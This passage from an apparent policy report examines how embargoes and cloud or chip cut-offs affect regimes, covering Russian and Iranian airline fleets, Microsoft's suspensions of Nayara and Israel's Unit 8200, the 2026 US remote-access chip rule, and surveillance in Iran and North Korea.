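Safety is harder to judge. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted over 800 equipment failures that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings in the first 11 months of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier (The Moscow Times, *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025*, 2025). Wear alone can hardly explain the increase, because the fleet had aged by only one year. The data come from a monitoring channel whose coverage may have become more thorough. The German safety company JACDEC also sees more minor incidents, but no notable rise in deaths or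 destroyed aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as It Seems*.

Russia had 18 air accidents in the first half of 2026, and 16 people died in eight of them (Prime's *В России в первом полугодии 2026 года произошло 18 авиапроисшествий* (2026)). The fatal accidents averaged two deaths each, so most of them presumably involved small aircraft. The worst recent crash, which killed 48 people in July 2025, involved a Soviet-built Antonov from 1976.

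### Four decades in Iran

Iran's experience shows what Russia may face later. The United States cut off most supplies to Iran after the revolution, and its export rules also cover European aircraft. An aircraft needs a US licence to go to Iran if controlled American content makes up more than 10% of its value, as it does in every large Airbus. For Russia the threshold is 25%, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that aircraft above it can have trouble getting fuel or service abroad.

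In January 2016 Iran's transport minister, Abbas Akhoundi, said that only 150 of the country's 250 airliners could fly, which meant 40% were grounded. In October 2021 an official of the Iranian airlines' association said that more than half the fleet, over 170 aircraft, was grounded, mainly for lack of engines and other parts. Estimates of the fleet's average age mostly range from 20 to 28 years, up to about twice the world average. In January 2019 an Iranian airline flew what was probably the world's last scheduled passenger service with a Boeing 727, which went out of production in 1984. All these figures predate the US-Israeli attack on Iran in 2026.

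Iran also kept acquiring aircraft. In 2015 Mahan Air, an airline under US sanctions, acquired nine used Airbus jets through an Iraqi company. In December 2022 four more left South Africa, supposedly for Uzbekistan, and landed in Iran. The fleet would have shrunk faster if the embargo had blocked these deliveries.

Five of Iran's worst airline crashes between 2002 and 2018 killed about 470 people. Iranian officials have often blamed sanctions for the country's poor safety record. Three of the five aircraft were Soviet or Ukrainian designs, for which American export rules were not the main obstacle to getting parts, although sanctions did push Iranian airlines towards such aircraft. In the 2018 crash, an ATR turboprop hit a mountain, and investigators mainly blamed the crew.

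The 2015 nuclear agreement eased the restrictions from January 2016. Iran Air ordered about 200 new aircraft from Airbus, Boeing and the French-Italian manufacturer ATR. By the time US sanctions returned in August 2018, it had received 16 of them, about 8% of the order: three from Airbus, 13 from ATR and none from Boeing.

### How fast the fleets decayed

The stages overlapped in Russia, and the early ones came quickly.

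| Step | Time after the cut-off in Russia |
|---|---|
| Using up existing stocks of parts | first two or three months |
| Buying through third countries | from the third month; easier after six to nine months |
| Stripping aircraft | within six months |
| Longer intervals between checks | unknown |
| Most of S7's newest jets on the ground | two years and nine months |
| A fifth of the main airlines' fleet on the ground | four years and four months |

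Longer intervals between checks have left the least public evidence, because airlines do not publicise them. Ordinary rules let an airliner fly for a few days with certain faults if its backup systems work, and a lenient regulator can extend such limits. There are some signs that Russian airlines run their engines very hard. In June 2026 the regulator kept three of Azur Air's nine aircraft on the ground because of abnormal engine readings (Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out Of* (2026)), which also means that it still enforces some limits.

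The share of aircraft on the ground in Russia rose to nearly ten percentage points above normal in a little over four years, or about 2.2 points a year. At that pace, half the fleet would be on the ground about 18 years after the cut-off. The actual time is probably shorter, because many parts have fixed service lives that may end at around the same time, and the figure leaves out aircraft that airlines have already retired. In Iran, where smuggled aircraft slowed the decline, it took about four decades for half the fleet to be on the ground. A range of 10 to 40 years seems reasonable for a large fleet under a leaky embargo.

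About four-fifths of the main Russian airlines' aircraft were flying in the summer of 2026. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman had predicted that the Russian fleet could shrink by more than half by that year, according to Odessa Journal. A regime that needed five years to consolidate its power would have had most of its airliners throughout that period.

### Servers and robots

Without spare parts, a stock of servers should in some respects hold up better than a fleet of airliners. Servers can run until they fail without endangering anyone, whereas an airline has to ground an aircraft before it becomes dangerous. If 50 out of 1,000 servers fail, the other 950 carry on. Stripping some machines to repair others should also work better, because a data centre has many identical machines and a technician can move a power supply or a memory module in minutes.

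However, servers are not built to last for decades as airliners are. The section on computing power estimates how quickly accelerators fail. Servers also become obsolete within a few years by commercial standards, while a 20-year-old Boeing still carries as many passengers as it did when new. Obsolescence matters little to a police force, though, because matching a face against a watch list takes no more computing power in a server's tenth year than in its first.

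Robots are closer to aircraft, because a regime would probably have too few of any one model to strip many for parts. It could ignore safety certificates, but a robot that falls over is of little use even if the regime accepts the danger. Humanoids might end up out of service, as S7's A320neos did, while simpler machines with common parts keep working.

A similar trade in parts is likely to develop for computer hardware. Airliner parts have serial numbers and maintenance histories, and most come from a few manufacturers who know their customers, yet Russian airlines found new suppliers within months. Ordinary server parts are more common and harder to trace, so they should be easier to get, though the newest accelerators are an exception.

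### Parts as a bargaining chip

Old and unreliable aircraft can still give foreign governments some leverage. Russia's trade minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in 2025 that aircraft parts Russia had bought for about $500 million were frozen in the United States, and that Moscow would ask for them in any peace talks. He also wanted Boeing and Airbus to recognise repairs that Russian companies made without them.

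In a deal in September 2025, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus released 52 prisoners and the United States lifted its sanctions on the state airline Belavia, which could then seek American parts for its Boeings. Human rights groups counted more than 1,000 political prisoners still in jail. The shortage of parts gave Lukashenko a reason to release some prisoners, but it came too late to weaken his hold on power, because he had crushed the mass protests against him in 2020 and 2021, before the main restrictions on aircraft parts.

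## Cut-offs of foreign cloud services

Once a foreign cloud provider closes an account, the customer can no longer use the rented servers. Leased airliners at a Russian airport, by contrast, remain within the customer's reach, and accelerators smuggled into Russia keep running whatever the US government decides.

### What a customer loses and what it can move

A cloud account usually provides storage and software as well as processors. When the provider suspends it, the customer's programs running there stop within minutes, including any that analyse video or transcribe calls. The provider normally keeps the stored data for a while (Microsoft does so for 90 days after a subscription ends), but a suspended customer may not be able to download it. Programs on the customer's own computers can fail too, because subscription software regularly checks that the subscription is still valid. Microsoft's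 Office programs stop letting users edit documents if they go more than 30 days without this check.

Losing the identity system can be worse than losing any single program, because many organisations use one cloud directory to check every employee's password. Without it, staff may be unable to log in even to software on servers in their own building. If email is also cut off, it is hard to tell them what to do.

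A customer can move files, email archives and ordinary databases to another provider or to its own servers, as long as it still has access to the data. It has to rewrite software built around one provider's own database or AI functions, which can take months. The customer also needs spare servers to move to, and a country under a chip embargo may not have them.

### Russian companies in 2024

In December 2023, the EU banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies and the Russian government. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts. A few days before the deadline, Softline, a Russian software distributor, told customers that Microsoft would suspend more than 50 cloud products, including its Azure computing platform and the business programs Power BI and Dynamics. Softline then said Microsoft had postponed the suspension to the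 end of March to give customers more time.

The US Treasury followed with its own ban on cloud services for the same kinds of software, announced on 12 June 2024 and effective from 12 September. Some smaller American firms left Russia altogether around that date. Notion, a service for notes and project planning, closed Russian accounts on 9 September after giving users time to export their data.

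Both bans were open-ended, but they don't seem to have stopped any large Russian company from operating. Customers had expected such bans since Microsoft halted new sales in 2022, and a presidential decree of March 2022 had already required state bodies and others running critical infrastructure to stop using foreign software on it by 2025. Many companies moved their email and documents to Yandex or VK, and their accounting to the Russian software maker 1C. Others kept old versions of Western programs on their own servers without updates.

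The domestic replacement is now a sizeable business. Russian spending on cloud services for AI reached 65.5 billion roubles in 2025, or very roughly $800 million, according to ComNews' *Российский рынок облачных сервисов для ИИ достиг 65,5 млрд руб. в 2025* (2026). But ComNews' *Затраты бизнеса на GPU-серверы возросли* (2026) reports that the average cost of a GPU configuration for Russian businesses rose fourfold in the 18 months to June 2026. Customers were also choosing more powerful machines, so the price of the same machine rose by less.

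### Nayara Energy in July 2025

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat with about 8% of India's refining capacity. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams, and Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its data despite having paid for its licences.

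The EU's sanctions on Nayara were the only legal ground for the cut-off. Neither the United States, where Microsoft is based, nor India, where Nayara is based, had imposed any. Microsoft presumably didn't want to risk its European business to keep serving one Indian refinery.

Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled, and Nayara dropped the case. The interruption lasted eight days. The refinery kept operating, but at a lower rate because shipowners and buyers were also avoiding the company.

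India's very large market and its government's objection to other countries' unilateral sanctions probably helped Nayara. A junta in a small country would have less to bargain with.

### Israel's Unit 8200 in September 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Those Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

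After Microsoft ordered a review, its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft based the decision on its terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and not on sanctions. It kept providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity, and set no date for restoring the disabled ones.

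By then the unit had had 50 days' warning. According to the Guardian, it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Moving the 11,500-terabyte archive would take just under 11 days at 100 gigabits a second, or 15 weeks at 10 gigabits a second. At the slower speed, if the unit had started on the day of the article and Microsoft had blocked all access on 25 September, it would have lost about half of the archive.

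This is the case closest to a regime watching a population, and it shows that a provider can act without a government order. But Microsoft acted only after journalists obtained leaked documents. In May 2025 it had said it found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, and cloud companies generally don't look at what their customers store. A secret police force that avoided leaks might keep its account for years.

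A company has also cut off service straight after a seizure of power. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, about two dozen Afghan government bodies used Google's servers for email. Reuters reported in early September that Google had temporarily locked an unspecified number of these accounts, because the messages could have helped the new rulers find former officials and their contacts. A former official said that the Taliban had asked him to preserve his ministry's data. A company can therefore deny new rulers the old government's records, provided it acts before they get the administrators' passwords.

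Grace periods like the one in the EU's software ban protect ordinary businesses, but they also weaken a cut-off by giving a security service time to copy its data and leave.

### The American rule on remote access

Until 2026, American export rules largely did not cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent out chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

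The company could not avoid the chip controls by building its own data centre in Malaysia either. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this rule still applied, which some exporters had doubted.

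The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Without waiting for the bill to become law, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

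Under the new rule, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.

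Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a single system. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the limit either, because the usual exemption for goods with little American content does not apply.

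Data centres that already served these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides each application individually, so the rule does not ban such services outright. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, but not generative AI.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The commerce secretary can add more countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

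### How much computing power the limit allows

The limit equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by the H100's TPP of 15,800). The table shows the same conversion for the A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2020, and the B200, which followed the H100. Their approximate TPPs come from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Accelerator | TPP | Number at the limit | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
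| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |

This is very little for training a leading model. Russia's AI companies received more than ten times as many servers in the Indian shipments of 2024. Training a model with roughly the computation used for GPT-4, which 8,000 H100s could finish in three months, would take 760 of them more than two and a half years.

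The limit leaves ample room to train smaller models. Yandex trained YaLM 100B on 800 A100s, a third of what the limit allows. Meta reported that training Llama 3 70B, its 2024 open-weight model, took 6.4 million H100-hours, which 760 chips could supply in just under a year. The limit applies to capacity, not the length of the rental, as SecurityLab's *Серверы за границей, разрешение из Вашингтона* (2026) points out, so a customer could run its 760 chips continuously and indefinitely.

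A regime could also rent chips from several providers. Five data centres with 750 H100s each would give it 3,750 without any of them passing the limit. Chips scattered like this are of little use for training one large model, but they would be enough for surveillance. One site could process camera footage from the capital, another footage from the second city, and a third phone calls. If one provider closed the regime's account, the regime would lose part of its capacity but could shift the most urgent work to the others.

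It is less clear whose access counts towards the limit. Wiley Rein describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves D:5 customers from the rest. If the limit applied to each customer, one data centre could give ten Russian companies access to 750 H100s each. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may clarify this.

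The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models, and the limit seems sensible for that purpose. It was not designed to stop a police ministry from running existing models, and 760 H100s may be plenty for that use, depending on the number of cameras and calls (see the estimate in the section on computing power). The ministry's practical problem would be bandwidth. A thousand cameras at 4 megabits a second each produce a constant 4 gigabits a second, so it would make sense to detect faces locally and send only the face images abroad.

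Other restrictions apply below the limit. Sberbank has been on the US Treasury's sanctions list since 2022, so a Kazakh provider that rented the bank even 50 accelerators could face secondary sanctions. Kazakhstan also belongs to another group of countries that need a US licence before advanced chips can be shipped to them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, strongly influenced the rule's timing. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, more than 100 times the value of all the Nvidia products that Yle found in Russian customs records.

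American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which would have been illegal. But the bureau had said for years that its rules did not cover remote access, which would include renting the chips to Chinese firms from Malaysia. Shipping and renting can look much the same to outsiders, because in both cases the same company buys the chips and the same customers use them.

The Megaspeed case has moved slowly, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The investigation began in 2024, and in 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.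 Singapore's police have found no offence so far. Megaspeed says it has followed the rules. It has also begun its own inquiry, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

A regime that needs only two or three years of rented computing could finish with it before investigators identify its provider's customers.

### The reaction in Russia

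Russian companies had become more interested in foreign data centres just before the rule appeared. Kommersant reported on 10 November that demand had risen noticeably after the drone strikes of October 2026, including for sites in Kazakhstan, and that almost 90% of the cloud capacity inside Russia was taken. Most customers wanted a backup in another country and did not plan to move their main systems. A week later Kommersant cited a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that at least three Russian data-centre operators were negotiating with providers in Central Asia about backup sites and GPU rental.

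Nikita Tsaplin, head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant that no technical method can identify every end user of rented computing power. An operator can identify its direct customer and monitor the kind of work the machines are doing, but finding out who ultimately benefits is much harder, especially if the customer rents through an intermediary.

Tsaplin still expects the rule to have an effect, because providers will fear losing their own supply of Nvidia and AMD chips, and the profit from a few Russian customers isn't worth that risk. Banks have avoided Russian payments for the same reason. The rule has the most force over large providers that buy new chips every year. A small company with a few hundred older accelerators and no plans to expand has much less to lose.

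Alexey Boyko, an independent telecoms analyst, thinks people will still find ways around the rule, but that renting will become harder and more expensive. Nikolai Bystryakov of RTK-TsOD, a large data-centre operator, expects little change, because the industry has been making do since 2022 with the hardware it has.

### Models offered as a service

A regime can depend on a foreign company for AI models as well as hardware. The developers of the most capable models mostly sell access over the internet and keep the trained parameters on their own servers or those of their cloud partners. If a developer cancels a customer's access key, every program that calls the model stops working. The customer usually also loses any version it has adapted with its own data, because that version is stored on those servers too.

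AI developers already restrict access by country. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended a similar restriction to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in such countries. Customers get around these limits with foreign accounts and resellers, but a security service could hardly build a permanent system on accounts that might be closed without warning, and using them would also expose its queries to the developer.

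In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for anti-China protests in the West. The tool itself seemed to run at least partly on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the developers lost ChatGPT's help but still had a working product.

A regime can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of fast memory in one server with eight H100s. The developer could still withhold later versions or change their licence, and the regime would then have to keep using the model it had or find another. T-Bank and other Russian companies have accepted that kind of dependence by building on Chinese models.

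## Surveillance under long embargoes in Iran and North Korea

Neither Iran nor North Korea has been able to buy Nvidia's AI accelerators legally or rent large amounts of American computing power. The United States has restricted trade with North Korea since 1950 and with Iran since 1979, and the UN later added sanctions. Both regimes are still in power, though Iran's survived a nationwide uprising and a war in 2026. They monitor their populations mostly with cheap or old equipment and large numbers of people.

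### Phones, filtering and dress rules in Iran

The Iranian state controls communications more effectively than public spaces. Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023) describes the main bodies: a telecoms regulator founded in 2003, a cyber police force from 2011, and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which has made the central decisions since 2012. These bodies block foreign websites and oversee the National Information Network, a domestic network that Iran began building around 2010. The network lets the government cut connections to the outside world while Iranian banks and official services keep working.

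In October 2022 The Intercept published leaked documents about SIAM, a program that gives Iran's telecom regulator access to mobile operators' systems. It can list the phones that were near a certain place, or push a phone from 4G down to 2G, which makes the phone almost useless for sending video and easier to intercept. This takes very little computing power or storage. If operators recorded the position of 90 million phones every ten minutes, at 50 bytes a record, they would produce about 650 gigabytes a day, and a year of records would fit on a dozen 20-terabyte disks.

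After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022 and mass protests followed, Iranian officials announced that facial recognition would identify women without a headscarf, so that officers would no longer have to confront them. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that some of this technology was in use. Officials flew drones over public places to look for uncovered women, and Amirkabir University in Tehran had facial recognition software at its entrance gate, according to AccessWDUN, an American local news site. Investigators believed that cameras on major roads were also used to find these women.

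But much of the enforcement that the mission described depends on people with phones. The police offer an app called Nazer to users they have vetted. A user who sees an uncovered woman in a car enters the number plate, place and time. The police then text a warning to the car's owner, and they can impound the car if the warnings are ignored. *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*, a news report on the findings, adds that the app was extended in September 2024 to ambulances, taxis and public transport. The authorities also confiscated the SIM cards of human rights defenders and shut down Instagram accounts, a member of the mission told UN News (2025).

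Nazer relies on a person, rather than software, to notice a woman's uncovered hair. The police then need a vehicle register and a list of phone numbers.

*Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025), a study by the digital rights group Holistic Resilience, concludes that Iran still lacks the technical ability to run full facial recognition in the streets. The state instead has a patchwork of local systems, in which Chinese cameras and a few pilot algorithms work alongside databases that link national identity numbers to SIM cards, phones and court records. The algorithms struggle to detect whether a woman is wearing a headscarf and to identify people in a protest.

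Face recognition is easier at the university gate, where people pass one at a time and close to the camera, and the software only has to compare them with the university's own students and staff. Street cameras capture small, badly lit faces, which the software may have to compare with millions of photographs. Sanctions may explain part of the gap, but good face recognition software has been free to download for years, and Chinese cameras often come with their own. Poor images and incompatible databases look like bigger obstacles, as they were for Russia's national video platform.

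Politics also limited enforcement. A headscarf law that parliament passed in 2023 would oblige public and private bodies to give the authorities access to their camera footage and location data. The government delayed the law in December 2024, apparently because it feared new protests, and by 2025 many women in Tehran were going out without headscarves.

### Tiandy's recorders

Tiandy's supply of cameras to Iran is unusually well documented. The video surveillance company is based in Tianjin, in northern China, and had sales of about $620 million in 2019 and branches in some 60 countries. Its founder, Dai Lin, owns over 95% of it, according to *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant*, an investigation by the American trade publication IPVM. Some of Tiandy's network video recorders, which collect and store video from a group of cameras, used Intel processors.

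FDD (2022), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions on Iran, cites the Iranian branch of Tiandy's own website and Instagram account as evidence of sales to Iran's security services, police and military. IPVM found an Instagram post boasting that Intel had designed and made "the heart" of one of Tiandy's servers. An American chip could therefore reach the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, inside an ordinary Chinese product.

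Intel stopped trading with Tiandy in December 2022 "following an internal review", according to Biometric Update's *US blacklists Tiandy Technologies as Intel washes its hands*. Intel had told IPVM well before then that it would look into the partnership. Around the time Intel withdrew, the United States announced that it was putting Tiandy on the Entity List, effective 16 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Tiandy's role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and its help in getting American goods to the Revolutionary Guards.

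The listing restricted Tiandy's purchases but not its sales, and its products stayed on sale in Iran. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that one Iranian distributor listed 18 offices across the country in July 2025. The distributor told prospective dealers that they could also represent Hikvision and Dahua, two larger Chinese camera makers on the Entity List. Another distributor's website named the national traffic police and the culture ministry among its customers in December 2025.

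Nobody has publicly identified the chips that replaced Intel's in the recorders that reach Iran. Chinese firms such as Rockchip make processors for video recorders, so Tiandy probably had alternatives, and it may also have bought Intel chips through dealers. A recorder mainly has to receive, compress and store video, which a cheap chip can easily do. Losing Intel may have meant slower servers at the top of Tiandy's range, but there is no sign that it left Iranian police short of recorders.

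Iran's supply of cameras may have been set to grow. According to a letter published by the Iranian news site Roydad24, Tehran's mayor planned contracts with unnamed Chinese companies that included €400 million for smart cameras. City documents named one vendor as "Tidndy", probably a misspelling of Tiandy. If each camera cost €1,000, including its share of servers and installation, the money would pay for 400,000 cameras, more than Moscow has. It isn't clear how many the city received.

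The role of other Chinese companies is less certain. The human rights group Article 19 reported in February 2026 that Hikvision, Huawei and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE were still operating in Iran, according to The Algemeiner's *China Played Key Role in Iran’s Digital Crackdown on Protesters, Report Shows* (2026). Alhurra's *Iranian Repression, with a Chinese Flavor* says that Hikvision left in 2021 and Huawei in 2022. Both accounts of Hikvision may be true in a sense, since a manufacturer can close its own business in a country while local distributors keep selling its cameras. Michael Caster, who leads Article 19's work on China, conceded to RFE/RL that there is "no smoking gun, per se", and that part of the case rests on context and history because the Chinese and Iranian governments are so secretive.

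### Iran's AI budget and its chips

In 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, called for the country to become one of the top ten in AI. The plan that followed set a target date of 2032 and envisaged $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained experts, according to *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future.

Iran has budgeted far less for AI than the United Arab Emirates, which had an AI budget of about $1.2 billion. Reports of the Iranian state's initial AI budget range from $50 million to about $100 million a year, and some may describe the same funds. In January 2025 Iran's National Development Fund agreed to add $15.6 million for projects at universities and research centres, plus $100 million in loans.

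There is no reliable public count of Iran's GPUs, but the budget gives a rough idea of how many the civilian programme could afford. If it had spent its entire annual budget of $100 million on H100s, it could have bought about 3,300 at the 2024 price of $30,000, or 1,700 at double that price. By comparison, the Indian shipments to Russia in 2024 probably contained around 8,000. Iran's programme also had to pay for staff, buildings and research, so it presumably bought far fewer. However, the Revolutionary Guards have their own money and smuggling networks, and could hold accelerators that appear in no civilian budget.

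In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which they said would keep working if the country were cut off from the global internet. That is technically plausible, since an open-weight model can run on a local server without an outside connection. But almost all the evidence about the platform comes from the officials' descriptions, which don't show how many people it could serve or whether the security services use it.

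Recorded Future blames the slow progress partly on Iran's isolation and partly on state control of the sector. A council reviewed 18,000 documents to make sure the new National AI Organization was free of Western influence. The organization opened in July 2024, and by March 2025 a semi-official news agency was suggesting the government might dissolve it.

### The uprising and war of 2026

Around the start of 2026, protests over Iran's collapsing economy grew into a nationwide uprising. The government cut off communications on 8 January, when opposition groups had called for mass marches. The blackout lasted more than a week, and security forces killed many protesters during it. Estimates of the dead ran into the thousands.

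A doctor in Tehran used an illegal Starlink satellite terminal to get around the internet blackout and message Roxana Saberi, an American journalist whom Iran once imprisoned. *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (Saberi, 2026) reproduces the deaths he reported from six hospitals in one night, which add up to about 217. Iran's opposition also depends on smuggled foreign hardware, and the state has good reason to stop the smuggling.

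A shutdown on this scale requires control of the telecoms companies but no AI. It prevents protesters from organising and hides the violence, but it also cuts off the data for any system that monitors what people post. The government evidently thought this worthwhile for a few weeks.

The repression continued after American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 75 people, including human rights experts and lawyers, and describes the fiercest repression in decades. Investigators summoned a 21-year-old student who had already been jailed for filming protests. Intelligence officers visited the family of a woman in Istanbul because of her Instagram posts and threatened to arrest her mother. Security forces took a 15-year-old boy from his bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a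 video confession.

The human rights group HRANA counted at least 2,003 executions in Iran in the year to October 2026, 29% more than the year before, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026). Many executions in Iran are for murder or drug offences, so the total includes more than political killings. However, UN experts warned that the state was using the death penalty to silence dissent.

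Kharon notes reports that the authorities used surveillance technology to monitor the protests and track dissidents. No evidence yet ties cameras to particular arrests, as the Moscow court records do. Social media posts, informers and seized phones could account for many of the identifications. The UN mission's report on April 2025 to February 2026 focuses on lethal force, mass arrests and executions, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026).

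### North Korea's cameras and phones

North Korea has taken surveillance much further than Iran, with fewer machines. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney 2024), written for 38 North, a programme of the Stimson Center in Washington, is the best study. Williams and Slavney interviewed 40 people who had escaped the country, surveyed 100 people still living there, and reviewed years of state television and technical journals. The samples are small, and the researchers could not choose them at random.

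By some estimates, as many as one in 20 North Koreans, or 1.3 million people in a population of about 26 million, have some role in the surveillance system. Every household belongs to a neighbourhood group of 20 to 40. The group's leader reports anything unusual, most of which a camera would miss, such as more visitors than normal or lights that go off at a different time.

Most or all of North Korea's surveillance cameras seem to come from China. The country imported at least 100,000 between 2009 and 2012, according to Chinese customs data cited in a South Korean newspaper. A local company typically rebrands them and adds North Korean software. About half of the residents in the survey had seen surveillance cameras, in places such as factories, government buildings and security agencies. State television also shows them in many city classrooms. Pyongyang's airport uses facial recognition,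 and the state photographs and fingerprints everybody who renews an identity card.

A UN resolution that China voted for has banned exports of machinery and electronics to North Korea since December 2017, but new cameras have kept arriving. Isihimaru and Kang (2025), writing for the Japanese news agency ASIAPRESS in November, reported that cities in the north of the country were replacing old cameras with better models, reportedly Chinese, and putting them in many more places. The upgrade seemed to include facial recognition. Williams has said in the South China Morning Post's *How Chinese surveillance technology helps North Korea* that the country "overly relies on imported Chinese technology". That reliance would give Beijing a great deal of leverage if it wanted to use it.

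Williams and Slavney identify several limits on North Korea's surveillance system. Some rural areas get electricity only a few days a year. The mobile network was too slow to carry much video, although a faster one began to appear in late 2023. Equipment from China must be bought with hard currency, which sanctions make scarcer. Computing power is also limited, and many systems seem to run on a computer near the cameras instead of in a data centre. This makes it harder for the state to follow one person across the country, but a head teacher can still watch every classroom from the office.

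North Korea controls phones more tightly than the streets. Ordinary subscribers can't call abroad or reach the internet, only a domestic network. An earlier study by Williams and the security researcher Niklaus Schiess found that the phones' software blocks files without a digital signature from the state or from the phone itself, so a smuggled South Korean film won't play on an unmodified phone. The software, which runs on a cheap phone chip, also takes screenshots that the user can see but not delete, so that an officer can check them later.

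Listening to calls takes more labour. The 2008 plans for North Korea's first 3G network provided for monitoring 2,500 people and intercepting 300 calls at a time, with a later expansion to 5,000 people. If the country has 6 or 7 million mobile subscribers, as outsiders estimate, 5,000 is fewer than one in a thousand. The real capacity may have grown since. But fear of being overheard also restrains people the equipment can't monitor. Many North Koreans believe that agents start listening after about five minutes, so they hang up and call again, and they avoid talking about politics.

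North Korea has also shown off military AI. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI and wanted such weapons to have top priority. He attended another drone test that September. The pictures show that the aircraft can fly and hit a target, but not whether a drone found the target itself or whose chip was on board. A single small module is enough for a drone to find its own target, as the Russian V2U shows, and a few hundred of these modules would fit in a suitcase.

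### With and without human enforcers

Iran and North Korea appear to be strong evidence that a regime can hold on to power without advanced AI hardware. North Korea's rulers have done so for more than seven decades. Iran's rulers put down an uprising and then survived months of air strikes. The tools that helped these regimes most were a means of shutting off the internet, phones that send data on their users to the state, and a few databases.

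Iran and North Korea are a skewed sample, though, because both regimes have survived. Bashar al-Assad's Syria was also under heavy sanctions and had a large and brutal secret police. It fell within two weeks, in December 2024, when its soldiers stopped fighting. Better cameras would hardly have saved it. Iran and North Korea may have lasted because their enforcers kept obeying, which a regime can't count on.

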